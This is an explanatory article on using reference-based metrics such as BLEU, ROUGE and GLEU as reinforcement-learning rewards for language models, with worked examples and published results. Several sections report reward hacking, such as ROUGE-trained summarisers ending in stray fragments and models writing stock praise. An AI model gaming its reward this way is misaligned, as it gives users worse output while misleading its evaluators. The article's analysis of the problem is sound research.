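# BLEU and other reference-based metrics as rewards in reinforcement learning of language models

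## How a comparison with a reference becomes a training reward

BLEU is a formula for scoring machine translation. It compares a program's output with a reference, a translation already accepted as correct, and gives a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the number of words and short phrases the two texts share. A group at IBM published it in 2002, and it became the field's standard measure. BLEU is one of several reference-based metrics, which are formulas or models that score an output by comparing it with one or more references. Researchers first used these metrics to compare finished systems. From about 2015 they also used them as rewards for training neural text generators with reinforcement learning. The language model writes a text, the metric scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring texts more likely.

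Researchers disagree about whether reference-based metrics make good rewards. Some hold that counting shared words pushes a model in the wrong direction. Others have found BLEU useful as an auxiliary reward, a second score that steadies training on a reward learned from human preferences. Some would replace the counting formulas with neural metrics trained on human ratings, while others think plain BLEU does well enough if the references are good. Much of this disagreement depends on how a comparison of two texts becomes a change in a model's parameters, a process that is mostly arithmetic.

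### BLEU and ROUGE

According to *BLEU Deconstructed* (2013), the rationale of BLEU is that a high-quality translation will share many n-grams with a human one. An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words or tokens (the words and word fragments that language models work with). For each n from 1 to 4, BLEU counts the n-grams in the output that also occur in the reference and divides by the number of n-grams in the output to get the n-gram precision, $p_n$.

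An n-gram earns credit at most as many times as it occurs in the reference, a rule called clipping. If the reference contains "the" twice and a program outputs "the the the the", clipping lowers the output's one-word precision from 4/4 to 2/4.

BLEU then takes the geometric mean of the four precisions and multiplies it by a brevity penalty:

$$\text{BLEU} = \min\left(1,\ e^{\,1-L_{\text{ref}}/L_{\text{out}}}\right)\times\left(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4\right)^{1/4}$$

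Here $L_{\text{ref}}$ and $L_{\text{out}}$ are the lengths of the reference and the output. The penalty is needed because precision alone favours short outputs. If a program wrote only the few words most likely to be correct, nearly all of them would be right. The penalty does not affect outputs at least as long as the reference. Papers usually multiply the score by 100, so a gain of "one BLEU point" is 0.01 on the original scale.

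Matches of single words and matches of longer runs measure somewhat different things. Lin and Och (2004), in *ORANGE*, compared versions of BLEU with human scores for eight Chinese–English translation systems. The version that used only single words had a correlation of 0.86 with judgements of adequacy (whether the translation carries the meaning) and 0.81 with judgements of fluency. With runs of up to four words, the correlations were 0.77 and 0.86. The sample is small and some of the error bars overlap, but the pattern is what one would expect, because long matches are evidence of natural word order and rephrasing easily breaks them.

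ROUGE is a family of overlap metrics used mostly for summaries. It emphasizes recall, which is how much of the reference the output recovers. ROUGE-2 is the share of the reference's pairs of adjacent words that also appear in the output. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps, and combines that sequence's share of the reference with its share of the output.

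### Scoring a single sentence

Suppose the reference is "the committee approved the budget on friday" and candidate A is "the committee approved the plan on friday". The one wrong word changes the meaning, since a committee may approve a plan without approving a budget. A's precision, the fraction of its word sequences that match the reference, is 6/7 for single words, 4/6 for two-word sequences, 2/5 for three-word sequences and 1/4 for four-word sequences. The sentences are the same length, so BLEU applies no length penalty and comes to 0.49.

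Candidate B, "on friday the panel passed the budget", keeps the meaning of the reference. Five of its seven words and two of its six two-word runs ("on friday" and "the budget") match the reference, but none of its three-word runs do. So $p_3$ and $p_4$ are zero, and because BLEU multiplies the precisions together, B scores zero, the same as a string of random words. ROUGE also ranks B below A, but doesn't give it zero. On ROUGE-2, A scores 0.67 and B scores 0.33, and on ROUGE-L they score 0.86 and 0.43.

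BLEU scores A higher because of what it counts, but B's zero is a separate problem that comes from using BLEU on single outputs, which it was not built for. BLEU is a corpus measure that pools the counts over a whole test set before dividing. If a test set consisted of just these two outputs, the pooled precisions would be 11/14, 6/12, 2/10 and 1/8, and the score would be 0.31. In a set of a thousand sentences, some four-word run is sure to match, so the score is not zero. In reinforcement learning, however, each output needs its own reward, so a model that improves from gibberish to candidate B gets no increase in reward.

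The usual fix is smoothing, which adjusts the counts so that no precision is zero. Lin and Och proposed adding one to the number of matches and the number of n-grams for every n above 1. Candidate B then has precisions of 5/7, 3/7, 1/6 and 1/5 and scores 0.32, while A rises to 0.59. *A Systematic Comparison of Smoothing Techniques for Sentence-Level BLEU* (Chen and Cherry, 2014) tested seven methods, including one that replaces a zero count with a small constant such as 0.1. Another, from the official toolkit of the US standards institute NIST, replaces the first zero with 1/2, the next with 1/4, and so on.

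The table applies some of these to the two candidates and to a third, C, "the committee approved the", which breaks off after four words. Every run in C matches the reference, so only the brevity penalty lowers its score.

| Score | A ("plan" for "budget") | B (faithful paraphrase) | C (broken off) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU, no smoothing | 0.49 | 0 | 0.47 |
| BLEU, 0.1 for a zero count | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
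| BLEU, NIST toolkit's smoothing | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| BLEU, add one for n above 1 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| GLEU | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.45 |

The reward for B thus ranges from 0 to 0.32, depending on a choice that many papers mention only briefly, if at all. B does not rank first or second in any row.

Smoothing improves the weak agreement between sentence-level BLEU and human judges. Chen and Cherry checked how often the metric ranked pairs of translations in the same order as the judges had. On translation into English, the rank correlation was 0.165 without smoothing and between 0.224 and 0.236 with it. The best method agreed with the judges on about 62 pairs in 100, compared with 58 for unsmoothed BLEU and 50 expected by chance. They also used each method to tune older, phrase-based translation systems, where the choice of smoothing made little difference. It is hard to say how far this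 result carries over to reinforcement learning, since such tuning sets at most a few thousand weights and averages over lists of 100 candidates per sentence.

GLEU, the last row of the table, avoids the problem in a different way. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) introduced it because BLEU works poorly on single sentences and training needed a reward for each one. GLEU counts all runs of one to four words together. It divides the number of matches by the number of runs in the output to get precision, and by the number in the reference to get recall, then takes the smaller of the two. A seven-word sentence has 7 + 6 + 5 + 4 = 22 such runs. Candidate A matches 13 of them and scores 0.59; B matches 7 and scores 0.32. Because GLEU doesn't multiply separate precisions for each length, missing a four-word match lowers the score without cancelling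 the credit for other matches. It also needs no brevity penalty, because a short output has low recall. C has perfect precision but matches only 10 of the reference's 22 runs.

### Metrics that do not count words

BLEU, ROUGE and GLEU measure overlap and contain no information about what words mean. If the reference says "committee", all three count "panel" as no closer a match than an unrelated word such as "giraffe". A learned metric is a neural network trained to predict human quality ratings; BLEURT and COMET are the best-known examples. It still takes a reference as input, but can in principle score B as a fair paraphrase.

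A reference-free metric, such as COMETKiwi, scores the output against the source text alone. Translation researchers call this task quality estimation. Such metrics are attractive for training because no one has to write references, but the score depends entirely on what the metric's network has learned.

### Why training on a metric calls for reinforcement learning

Language models normally learn by predicting the next word. The model receives a source text and the first few words of the reference, assigns a probability to every word that could come next, and the training algorithm raises the probability of the word the reference has in that place. This is maximum-likelihood training, and its objective is a sum of logarithms over the words $y^*_t$ of the reference $y^*$:

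$$\sum_t \log P_\theta(y^*_t \mid y^*_1,\dots,y^*_{t-1},\,x)$$

where $x$ is the source and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters.

In 2015 two groups argued that this was the wrong objective for systems that people would judge by BLEU. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) described two faults in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*. The first, which they called exposure bias, is that the model only continues correct text during training but has to continue its own text in use, so an early mistake leaves it with text unlike any it was trained on, and more mistakes follow. The second is that the training loss scores one word at a time, whereas the evaluation scores the whole text.

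An earlier remedy for the first fault sometimes fed the model its own words during training but kept the reference's words as targets. Ranzato and colleagues gave an example of how this goes wrong. If the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has so far written "I took a walk", the target for the next position is still "walk", so the model learns to write the word twice. A score for the finished text avoids this problem because it does not require a particular word at each position.

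Wu and colleagues also criticized maximum likelihood for not encouraging any ranking among incorrect outputs. Candidate A, candidate B and a string of gibberish are all absent from the training data. A metric can give them different scores, though it doesn't always rank them correctly.

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which cannot optimize BLEU directly because it relies on how the objective changes when each parameter changes by a tiny amount. BLEU depends on which words the model outputs, and a tiny change in the parameters usually leaves those words, and therefore the score, the same. Occasionally a word changes and the score jumps. The derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere and does not exist at the jumps.

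Reinforcement learning gets round this by changing the question. It treats the model as a policy, a probability distribution over outputs, and maximises the reward that the policy earns on average. In the form that Wu and colleagues used, the objective for one source text is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_{y} P_\theta(y \mid x)\; r(y, y^*)$$

The sum runs over all possible outputs $y$, and $r$ is the reward, such as smoothed BLEU or GLEU. Each output has a fixed reward, so only the probabilities depend on the parameters, and they change smoothly.

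Nobody can carry out that sum, because there are far too many outputs. But the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, and this lets one rewrite the gradient of $J$ as an average over outputs that the model itself produces:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_\theta}\left[\,\left(r(y,y^*) - b\right)\,\nabla \log P_\theta(y \mid x)\,\right]$$

REINFORCE, from 1992, is the basic policy gradient algorithm. It samples an output, scores it with the metric, and adjusts the model's parameters to make that output more likely in proportion to its score. The metric can be a black box, since the algorithm only uses the number it returns.

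The quantity $b$ is a baseline. Subtracting it does not change the average, provided that it does not depend on the sampled output, because probabilities always sum to one and their changes therefore cancel. What it does change is the noise. Suppose the model samples candidates A and B, with smoothed BLEU scores of 0.59 and 0.32. Without a baseline both scores are positive, so both samples push their own probability up, and the preference for A emerges only after many samples. If $b$ is the average of the two, A gets about +0.14 and B about −0.14, and the direction is clear at once. (It is also, in this case, the wrong direction. The policy gradient transmits the metric's ranking faithfully and has no way to correct it.)

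### MIXER and minimum risk training

The first attempts to train with such a reward had trouble when the policy started from random parameters. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10^{40}$ ten-word sentences, and a random policy will essentially never produce one that shares a four-word run with the reference. Ranzato and colleagues reported that they never got plain REINFORCE to converge in a reasonable time on any of their tasks.

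The MIXER algorithm first trains the model on next-word prediction. It then keeps that loss for all but the last two or three words of each text. The model generates those last words itself and learns from the reward through a policy gradient. After some passes through the data, the generated part grows by another two or three words, and this repeats until the policy gradient covers the whole text. The baseline comes from a small regression that predicts the final reward from the network's internal state at each word.

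MIXER beat ordinary training on all three tasks in the paper. ROUGE-2 rose from 13.0 to 16.2 on headline writing, and BLEU rose from 17.7 to 20.7 on German–English translation and from 27.8 to 29.2 on image captions. The models were tiny recurrent networks by later standards, and each was scored on the metric it had been trained to optimise, so the gains show little more than that the method can optimise a metric. Training on ROUGE also made the headline model worse on BLEU, where it scored 5.8, compared with 8.2 for the model trained on neither metric and 9.3 for the one trained on BLEU.

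Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, reached the same goal by a slightly different road. They spoke of a loss $\Delta(y, y^*)$ to minimise, by default the negative of smoothed sentence-level BLEU, and called its expected value the risk. Where MIXER learns from one sampled output at a time, minimum risk training draws a set $S$ of candidates for each source sentence, adds the reference itself to the set, and computes the expected loss over the set exactly:

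$$\tilde R(\theta) = \sum_{y \in S} Q(y)\,\Delta(y,y^*), \qquad Q(y) = \frac{P_\theta(y \mid x)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{y' \in S} P_\theta(y' \mid x)^{\alpha}}$$

The weights $Q$ are the model's own probabilities, rescaled to sum to one over the candidates. Training consists only of shifting probability towards the candidates with better scores, which lowers the risk. In the paper's toy example, three candidates have losses of −1.0, −0.3 and −0.5. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 has a risk of −0.50. Changing the probabilities to 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 lowers the risk to −0.83.

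Shen and colleagues settled on 0.005 for the exponent $\alpha$ and found that 0.1 gave much worse results. At 0.005, a candidate to which the model assigns a million times the probability of another gets only about 7% more weight, so training compares the candidates on nearly equal terms. About 100 samples per sentence were enough, and 200 brought no significant gain.

On Chinese–English test sets, the method added up to 7.2 BLEU points over maximum likelihood. The gains were much smaller for English–French (29.9 to 31.3) and English–German (16.5 to 18.0). The researchers suggested two possible reasons: the Chinese–English data had four references per sentence where the others had one, and Chinese and English are further apart, so there is more structure to get right. Two evaluators also compared 100 pairs of translations without knowing which system had produced which. Both preferred the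 translation from the system trained on BLEU in just over half the cases, and the one from the maximum-likelihood system in a little under a quarter. The test was small, but it gives some evidence, independent of BLEU scores, that training on BLEU improved the translations.

The method was still in use in 2023, when *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* used the same risk formula to train translation models on a range of automatic metrics and study how each one affects them. Any metric can be used, because the formula doesn't require differentiating $\Delta$.

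### Group relative policy optimisation

Much of the recent work on language models uses group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. For each prompt the model writes a group of outputs, say eight or sixteen, and each receives a reward $r_i$. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each output:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward in the group and $s$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The group's mean serves as the baseline, so there is no need for a separate model to predict the reward. The idea of a group was not new. Wu and colleagues had subtracted the mean reward of 15 samples in 2016. Minimum risk training does the same thing implicitly: differentiate its formula and each candidate's loss appears minus the weighted average loss of the set.

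GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which has consequences for metrics like BLEU. If a group consists of candidates A, B and C from the table, scored with add-one smoothing, the mean is 0.46 and the standard deviation is 0.11. The advantages are then about +1.2 for A, −1.3 for B and +0.1 for C. The model therefore learns to write the wrong noun, as in A, and to avoid the faithful paraphrase in B. It also learns, very slightly, to stop mid-sentence, as in C.

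GRPO compares each output's score only with the others in its group, so an error that shifts all the scores by the same amount does no harm. If a prompt is so hard that every output has an unsmoothed BLEU of zero, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from it, which is a practical reason to smooth. The effect may be worse when the outputs are about equally good and their scores lie between 0.31 and 0.33, because dividing by the standard deviation makes these trivial differences as large as those in a group that runs from 0.1 to 0.9. An unreliable ranking of similar outputs therefore does harm, and on the evidence from Chen and Cherry, sentence-level BLEU ranks pairs of translations not much better than chance.

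### Reward models, the KL penalty and reward hacking

For open-ended tasks such as answering questions or giving advice there is often no text that one could call the correct answer. The standard source of reward there is a reward model, a neural network $R$ that learns from comparisons. People, or another model, look at two outputs for the same prompt and pick the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical account of paired comparisons, says that the probability of preferring output $y_w$ to output $y_l$ depends on the difference between their scores, and training minimises

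$$-\log \sigma\left(R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_l)\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If the two scores are equal, the predicted probability is one half and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred output leads by 2, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding the same constant to every score does not change the probability or the loss. BLEU always lies between 0 and 1, so anyone who wants to add it to these scores has to decide how to put them on a common scale.

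Whatever the reward, training usually includes a KL penalty (after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another). It is a charge for moving away from the model that training started with. The quantity to maximise becomes

$$r(y) - \beta \log \frac{P_\theta(y \mid x)}{P_{0}(y \mid x)}$$

where $P_0$ is the starting model and $\beta$ sets the price. Suppose the policy now gives some output 20 times the probability it had at the start. The logarithm of 20 is about 3, so with $\beta$ at 0.05 the charge is 0.15, a good part of the gap between candidates A and B. The point is to keep the model's general command of language, which the reward does not measure, from wearing away while the reward goes up. The early systems had a cruder device for a similar purpose. Wu and colleagues added the ordinary next-word objective to the expected reward with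 a weight of 0.017, which tied the model to the reference texts instead of to its own earlier behaviour.

The penalty is needed because of reward hacking, which means raising the reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. Any reward is only a proxy, so an optimiser will find ways to do this. BLEU guards against the crudest ones. Clipping removes the benefit of repeating a common word, and the brevity penalty lowers the score of an output that contains only a short fragment likely to match the reference. The brevity penalty is weak on single sentences, however. Candidate C leaves out what the committee approved and when, yet its unsmoothed BLEU score is within 0.02 of that of a complete sentence with one wrong word. Reward hacking can also be much harder to see than a broken-off sentence. Wu and colleagues raised BLEU by reinforcement learning but found no matching gain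 in human evaluation.

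## The case that overlap metrics mislead training

Researchers who distrust overlap metrics as rewards mostly accept them for comparing finished systems. They object that a metric can rank existing systems tolerably well and still be a poor training target, because training produces outputs that score higher without being better. The main evidence dates from 2016 to 2022. Much of it concerns summaries, and most of the models were tiny by present standards.

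Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) argue in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* that an evaluation metric has to rank texts of every level of quality, while a reward mainly has to separate the best outputs from the mediocre and bad ones. In their view, ROUGE works well enough as an evaluation metric when its scores are averaged over many documents, but it measures the quality of single summaries so poorly that it "severely misleads" training.

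They checked this against human ratings of 2,500 summaries, five for each of 500 news articles. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.26 to 0.29 for ROUGE-1 (which counts single words), ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L, and 0.26 to 0.32 for versions of BLEU. They called a summary good if its average rating was at least 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1 and it ranked in the top two for its article. Only 39% of the summaries classed as good by their ROUGE-L scores met that standard, compared with 41% for BLEU with runs of up to four words.

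Low correlations with human ratings do not by themselves show that a metric misleads training. Random errors largely cancel when averaged over a thousand texts, so a metric with a correlation of 0.3 on single summaries can still rank systems. They also cancel at least partly in training, because the policy gradient sums over many thousands of outputs, so a reward with only random errors slows learning. Systematic errors do the damage, because the model can repeatedly collect undeserved reward by writing in a particular way. Finding out whether overlap metrics have such errors requires optimising them and then asking people to read the results.

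### Higher BLEU without better translations

In 2016, Wu and colleagues in Google's translation group trained an English–French system on next-word prediction until it stopped improving, which took about six days on 96 graphics processors. They then trained it for another three days on a mixed objective, the expected GLEU score plus next-word prediction at a weight of 0.017. BLEU on the English–French test set rose from 38.95 to 39.92, averaged over eight models. On English–German, it fell from 24.67 to 24.60, even though it had risen by about 0.4 on the development data.

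For the human evaluation, the researchers combined eight English–French models into one system, in one version with reinforcement learning and one without. People fluent in both languages rated translations of 500 sentences on a scale from 0 to 6. Reinforcement learning raised the BLEU score from 40.35 to 41.16, but the average rating went from 4.46 to 4.44.

The same raters gave 3.87 to an older phrase-based system, which had a BLEU score of 37.0. BLEU therefore ranked the old and new systems correctly, and each BLEU point between them corresponded to about 0.18 points of human rating. At that rate, reinforcement learning should have added about 0.14 to the rating. The calculation is rough, but it illustrates the critics' argument that the extra BLEU from training on a closely related metric apparently did not reflect better quality, even though differences in BLEU between systems did.

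Wu and colleagues offered three possible explanations. The sample may have been too small, the gain of 0.81 BLEU may have been too slight for raters to notice, or BLEU may not match quality as people judge it. Only the last supports the case against the metric, and the experiment doesn't show which is correct. In the small blind test of minimum risk training the year before, both evaluators had preferred the system trained on BLEU, but the BLEU gains there had been as large as seven points.

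Google could also get part of its gain from reinforcement learning by adjusting how a trained model searches for its translation. It used two adjustments, one to correct for length and one to penalise skipping parts of the source. These raised the ordinary model's BLEU on development data from 30.3 to 31.4, but the model trained with reinforcement learning only went from 32.0 to 32.2, so the advantage of reinforcement learning shrank from 1.7 points to 0.8. The model trained with reinforcement learning seems to have partly learned to cover the whole sentence at about the right length, which is a real improvement but one that the search adjustments already supplied. Google left reinforcement learning out of its experiments on production data, because the results had cast doubt on whether it improved "real translation quality or simply the BLEU metric".

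### Summaries that score well and read badly

Training on the metric did no visible harm in Google's experiment, but it went worse in summarisation. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained a recurrent network on about 287,000 articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, with ROUGE-L as the reward. For each article, the model wrote one summary by sampling and another by taking the likeliest word at every step, and the second summary's score served as the baseline for the first. They had also tried ROUGE-2, but the resulting summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often broke off mid-sentence.

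They compared three versions of the model. One learned only from next-word prediction. Another started from there and continued on ROUGE-L alone. The last used a mixed loss, a weighted sum of the reinforcement learning loss $L_{\text{RL}}$ and the next-word loss $L_{\text{ML}}$:

$$L_{\text{mixed}} = \gamma\, L_{\text{RL}} + (1-\gamma)\, L_{\text{ML}}, \qquad \gamma = 0.9984$$

Five raters then scored the summaries of each of 100 articles from 1 to 10 for readability and relevance (how well the summary captures the article's important parts), without knowing which model had written which. The version trained on ROUGE-L alone had the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores, but its summaries were easily the least readable.

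Two years later, in *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models*, Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues (2019) added a ROUGE-L reward to a different summariser that already had higher ROUGE scores. Three English speakers rated its summaries of 50 articles. The two studies used different raters, so the human scores are only comparable within each study.

| Study | Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
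|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulus and colleagues | Next-word prediction | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| | ROUGE-L reward alone | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| | Mixed loss | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |
| Scialom and colleagues | Next-word prediction | 42.24 | 37.44 | 7.07 | 5.82 |
| | ROUGE-L reward added | 45.62 | 41.60 | 2.14 | 5.48 |

The model with the best ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L in the table scored only 2.14 out of 10 for readability.

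Both groups saw summaries that began sensibly and became incoherent towards the end. One of the articles in the 2017 study was about the racing driver Jenson Button, who had missed his 100th race for McLaren. The model trained on ROUGE-L alone opened with two good sentences taken almost word for word from the article, continued with "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." and finished with a string of stray words, each followed by a full stop. This summary had a ROUGE-1 of 50, while the other two versions scored 42 and 44 on the same article.

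The arithmetic of ROUGE-L helps to explain why stray words pay. With equal weight on recall and precision, the score is

$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2L}{m+n}$$

where $L$ is the length of the longest sequence of words that output and reference share, and $m$ and $n$ are the lengths of the two texts. One more word in the output adds 1 to the denominator. If the word extends the shared sequence, it also adds 2 to the numerator. It follows that an extra word raises the expected score whenever its chance of extending the match is greater than half the current score. For a summary that scores 0.39, about the average for the model trained on ROUGE-L alone, one chance in five is enough. A word like "in" or "and" can easily offer that while some of the reference is still unmatched, and the formula takes no account of whether the words form a sentence. This is a systematic error of just the kind that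 training can exploit.

Scialom and colleagues also tested whether the ROUGE-trained summaries still held the content of the article. The test blanks out a name in a sentence from the article and has a question-answering model fill it in after reading only the summary. Training on ROUGE-L lowered the score for correct answers from 14.9 to 13.6, and the average probability that the model gave to the right answer from 40.1% to 37.9%. ROUGE-2 also fell, from 17.8 to 16.3, while the other two ROUGE scores rose. These drops are modest compared with the collapse in readability, but by this test, the summaries with more overlap were no more informative.

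In other runs, the researchers combined ROUGE-L with the two question-answering scores. Readability was 5.94 when all three had equal weight, and 6.96 when the weights came from a regression on human ratings, which gave ROUGE-L 23% of the total. Readability therefore fell as ROUGE's share of the reward rose from about a quarter to a third to the whole. These shares are approximate because the measures have different spreads, but the researchers also blamed the heavier ROUGE weight for the worse text.

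A ROUGE reward can lead a model to choose its content badly, as well as to write unreadable endings. Böhm and colleagues used a system in which one model extracts whole sentences from an article and another rephrases them. They trained the extractor once with ROUGE rewards and once with a reward learned from human ratings. Since the extractor could only pick complete sentences, it could not add fragments. The ROUGE version scored one point higher on ROUGE-L (38.5 against 37.5), but three people who read summaries of 20 articles gave it an average of 1.75 out of 3, compared with 2.20 for the other version. Six of its 20 summaries contained redundant sentences, compared with two for the other version. The sample was small, although the difference in ratings was statistically significant.

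### Choosing by ROUGE without training on it

These results could be due to the training method instead of the metric. Reinforcement learning on text was unstable in those years, and some researchers doubt that such training learns from the reward at all. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI avoided this problem by testing selection without further training. They took a model with 1.3 billion parameters that had learned to summarise Reddit posts from human examples, drew N summaries of each post from it, and kept the one with the highest score. The model stayed the same, so every candidate was a summary it could already have written. A larger N makes the selection stricter, and they tested values up to 2,048.

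"Learning to summarize from human feedback" compared ROUGE with three reward models as ways to select the best of N sampled summaries. It measured quality as the share of selected summaries that hired labellers preferred to the human-written reference. With ROUGE, quality peaked at a smaller N and at a substantially lower level than with any of the reward models, then fell as N increased further.

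Among a couple of thousand summaries by the same competent model, the one with the highest ROUGE is apparently not especially good. This is probably the cleanest evidence against the metric, because it involves no training that could have gone wrong. Reward models also fail when optimised far enough. Models that Stiennon and colleagues trained hard against an early reward model wrote worse summaries than models they trained more lightly. But ROUGE failed sooner, and had improved the summaries less by that point.

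### Three separate faults

Critics of overlap metrics tend to list their faults together, but the faults do different damage and call for different remedies.

One fault is that overlap metrics do not measure meaning, which is why candidate A scored higher in the committee example despite its wrong noun. Stiennon and colleagues noted that shuffling the sentences of a summary largely leaves ROUGE unchanged, while their reward models usually scored the original order higher. The stray words in the Button summary are another example of this fault. It does the most harm in training because it leaves so many ways to raise the score without improving quality. Extra references do not fix it, since they can raise the score of a good paraphrase but never lower the score of a false sentence.

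Another fault is that the metrics give too little credit to valid rewordings, which is why candidate B, the faithful paraphrase, scored so low. The effect on training is milder, because a model that loses reward for good paraphrases will drift towards the wording of the references, which may be dull but was at least chosen by a person. Extra references help, as each one adds phrasings that can match. This fault is not a reason to go back to next-word prediction, which is even stricter, as Paulus and colleagues pointed out. The training experiments offer little direct evidence that it does harm.

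The last fault of overlap metrics is that they agree less with human judgement as the policy improves. Stiennon and colleagues took pairs of summaries by the same model and checked how often ROUGE gave the higher score to the one a labeller had preferred. For two models trained only on human examples, it did so in about 57% of pairs. For a model trained on human feedback, it did so in 50%, which is no better than chance.

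Some of that fall was not specific to ROUGE. Labellers also agreed less with one another on the better model's summaries (60% of pairs, compared with 69% and 71% for the other two models), presumably because the two summaries in each pair were closer in quality. The larger reward model's agreement with labellers fell from about 70% to 62%. But measured above the 50% expected by chance, the labellers and the reward model kept about half of their agreement or more, while ROUGE lost all of it. Always picking the longer summary would have matched the labellers' choices 56% of the time, more often than ROUGE did.

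Closeness to a reference is a sign of quality as long as the reference is better than the output. Labellers preferred the summaries of the largest human-feedback model to the references about 65% of the time, even after a correction for length, so moving its summaries closer to the references would often have made them worse. The same model's ROUGE scores were slightly lower than those of the models trained on human examples, which suggests that ROUGE was also becoming unreliable for ranking systems, its original purpose.

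How soon a policy reaches that stage depends on the references. All three summarisation training experiments used the CNN and Daily Mail collection, whose references were weak. Stiennon's labellers rated them at 5.54 out of 7, compared with 6.23 for the first three sentences of the article. The opening sentences were longer, which explains most of the gap but not quite all of it. The references are highlights from the news sites, often written for readers who had already seen the headline. The researchers looked at 20 cases where labellers had preferred the opening sentences by three points or more. The reference left out a key point in 13 of them and contained information that was not in the article in 10. Some of the problems blamed on ROUGE may therefore be due to poor references. Later work found that BLEU matches the judgements of chatbot users rather well when the references are good,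 but better references would not reduce the reward for fragments.

### What mixed objectives repair

Defenders of these metrics can reply that nobody needs to train on ROUGE alone. Google's mixed objective left translations about as good as before. In the 2017 summarisation study, the mixed version beat plain next-word prediction on readability, relevance and every ROUGE score. The human ratings rose by only about 0.3 points out of 10, but if those gains are real, training with the metric improved the summaries in ways that readers valued.

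A small weight on next-word prediction was apparently enough to keep the sentences intact. With $\gamma$ at 0.9984, a sampled summary that beats its baseline by 0.05 on ROUGE-L gets about 30 times the weight of the reference summary. But rewards from sampled summaries push the model in different directions from one sample to the next, while next-word prediction pushes it towards the human-written reference in every update.

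A KL penalty serves much the same purpose, and Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022) tested it more widely in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*. They released RL4LMs, a software library for training language models on arbitrary rewards, and a benchmark of seven tasks, including summarisation, translation and dialogue. They trained each model on a single metric, such as BLEU, ROUGE or METEOR (a similar, older metric), then evaluated it on all the metrics. Training on many of these single metrics improved on supervised training, provided the text stayed coherent. Supervised training followed by reinforcement learning usually worked best, and it beat supervised training alone on the automatic measures in six of the seven tasks.

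The KL penalty was essential to this. The clearest figures come from a task where the model continued film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the reward rather than an overlap metric. Without the penalty, its sentiment score rose from 0.60 to 0.84, but its text became much less natural, and it began writing stock praise such as "I highly recommend this movie to all!" regardless of the review.

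The penalty's effect also depends on which model it keeps the policy close to. Two of the tasks were to write a sentence containing a given set of words and to describe highlighted cells of a table. The starting model without supervised training on the tasks was bad at both, and a policy kept close to it learned to repeat parts of the input. Copying is a natural way to raise overlap in such tasks because the reference has to use many of the same words. It was much less of a problem when the starting model had supervised training on the task.

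The reply has some force, but accepting it means giving up the claim that the metric can serve as the objective on its own. Something else has to keep the text natural, and adding it removes part of the apparent gain. In the 2017 study, training on ROUGE-L alone raised ROUGE-L by 3.6 points over next-word prediction, while the mixed loss raised it by 1.4. Much of the 2.2-point difference presumably came from the kind of text that readers had marked down.

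The addition also repairs only what it covers. Next-word prediction and the KL penalty both favour natural-sounding language, and a sentence can sound natural and be false. The mixed model's summary of the Button article has no fragments, but it says that "Button was his team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain", which the article does not say and which makes little sense. (The model trained on next-word prediction alone also made up a fact about Button, so ROUGE didn't cause the problem. It just did nothing to correct it.)

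Mixing the reinforcement learning loss with a next-word prediction loss does not always work either. Scialom and colleagues did this in all their reinforcement learning runs, including the one whose readability fell to 2.14. It is unclear how much weight next-word prediction had in that run. Their question-answering rewards worked best when the two losses had equal weight, and they took this as a sign that a more sensible reward has less need for near-perfect tuning of the balance.

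Human judgements in the 2022 benchmark suggest a less obvious form of the same problem. They usually agreed with the automatic metrics once the text was natural enough. But on two of the five tasks that people judged, they favoured the supervised model over one trained further with reinforcement learning, which the metrics had ranked higher. Ramamurthy and colleagues suspected reward hacking that the metrics had failed to detect. They also trained a reward model on people's choices within 417 pairs of sentences and compared it with METEOR as a reward for the sentence-writing task. People preferred the output of the model trained with this reward model in 682 comparisons and that of the METEOR-trained model in 587. The difference, 54% to 46%, was statistically reliable but fairly small, and both models had supervised training and a KL penalty.

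## The case for adding BLEU to a learned reward

Google and Paulus et al. stabilized an overlap reward by adding next-word prediction. Several recent translation systems do roughly the reverse, adding BLEU to stabilize a main reward that comes from a neural network's quality score. Their developers mostly concede that BLEU measures meaning poorly, and they rely on the network for that. They worry that the network's scores are reliable only on text like its training data, while reinforcement learning keeps changing the text the policy produces. Eventually the policy produces something that the network overrates, and training then makes it more common. BLEU isn't learned from data, so however much the policy changes, a high score still requires sharing words with the reference.

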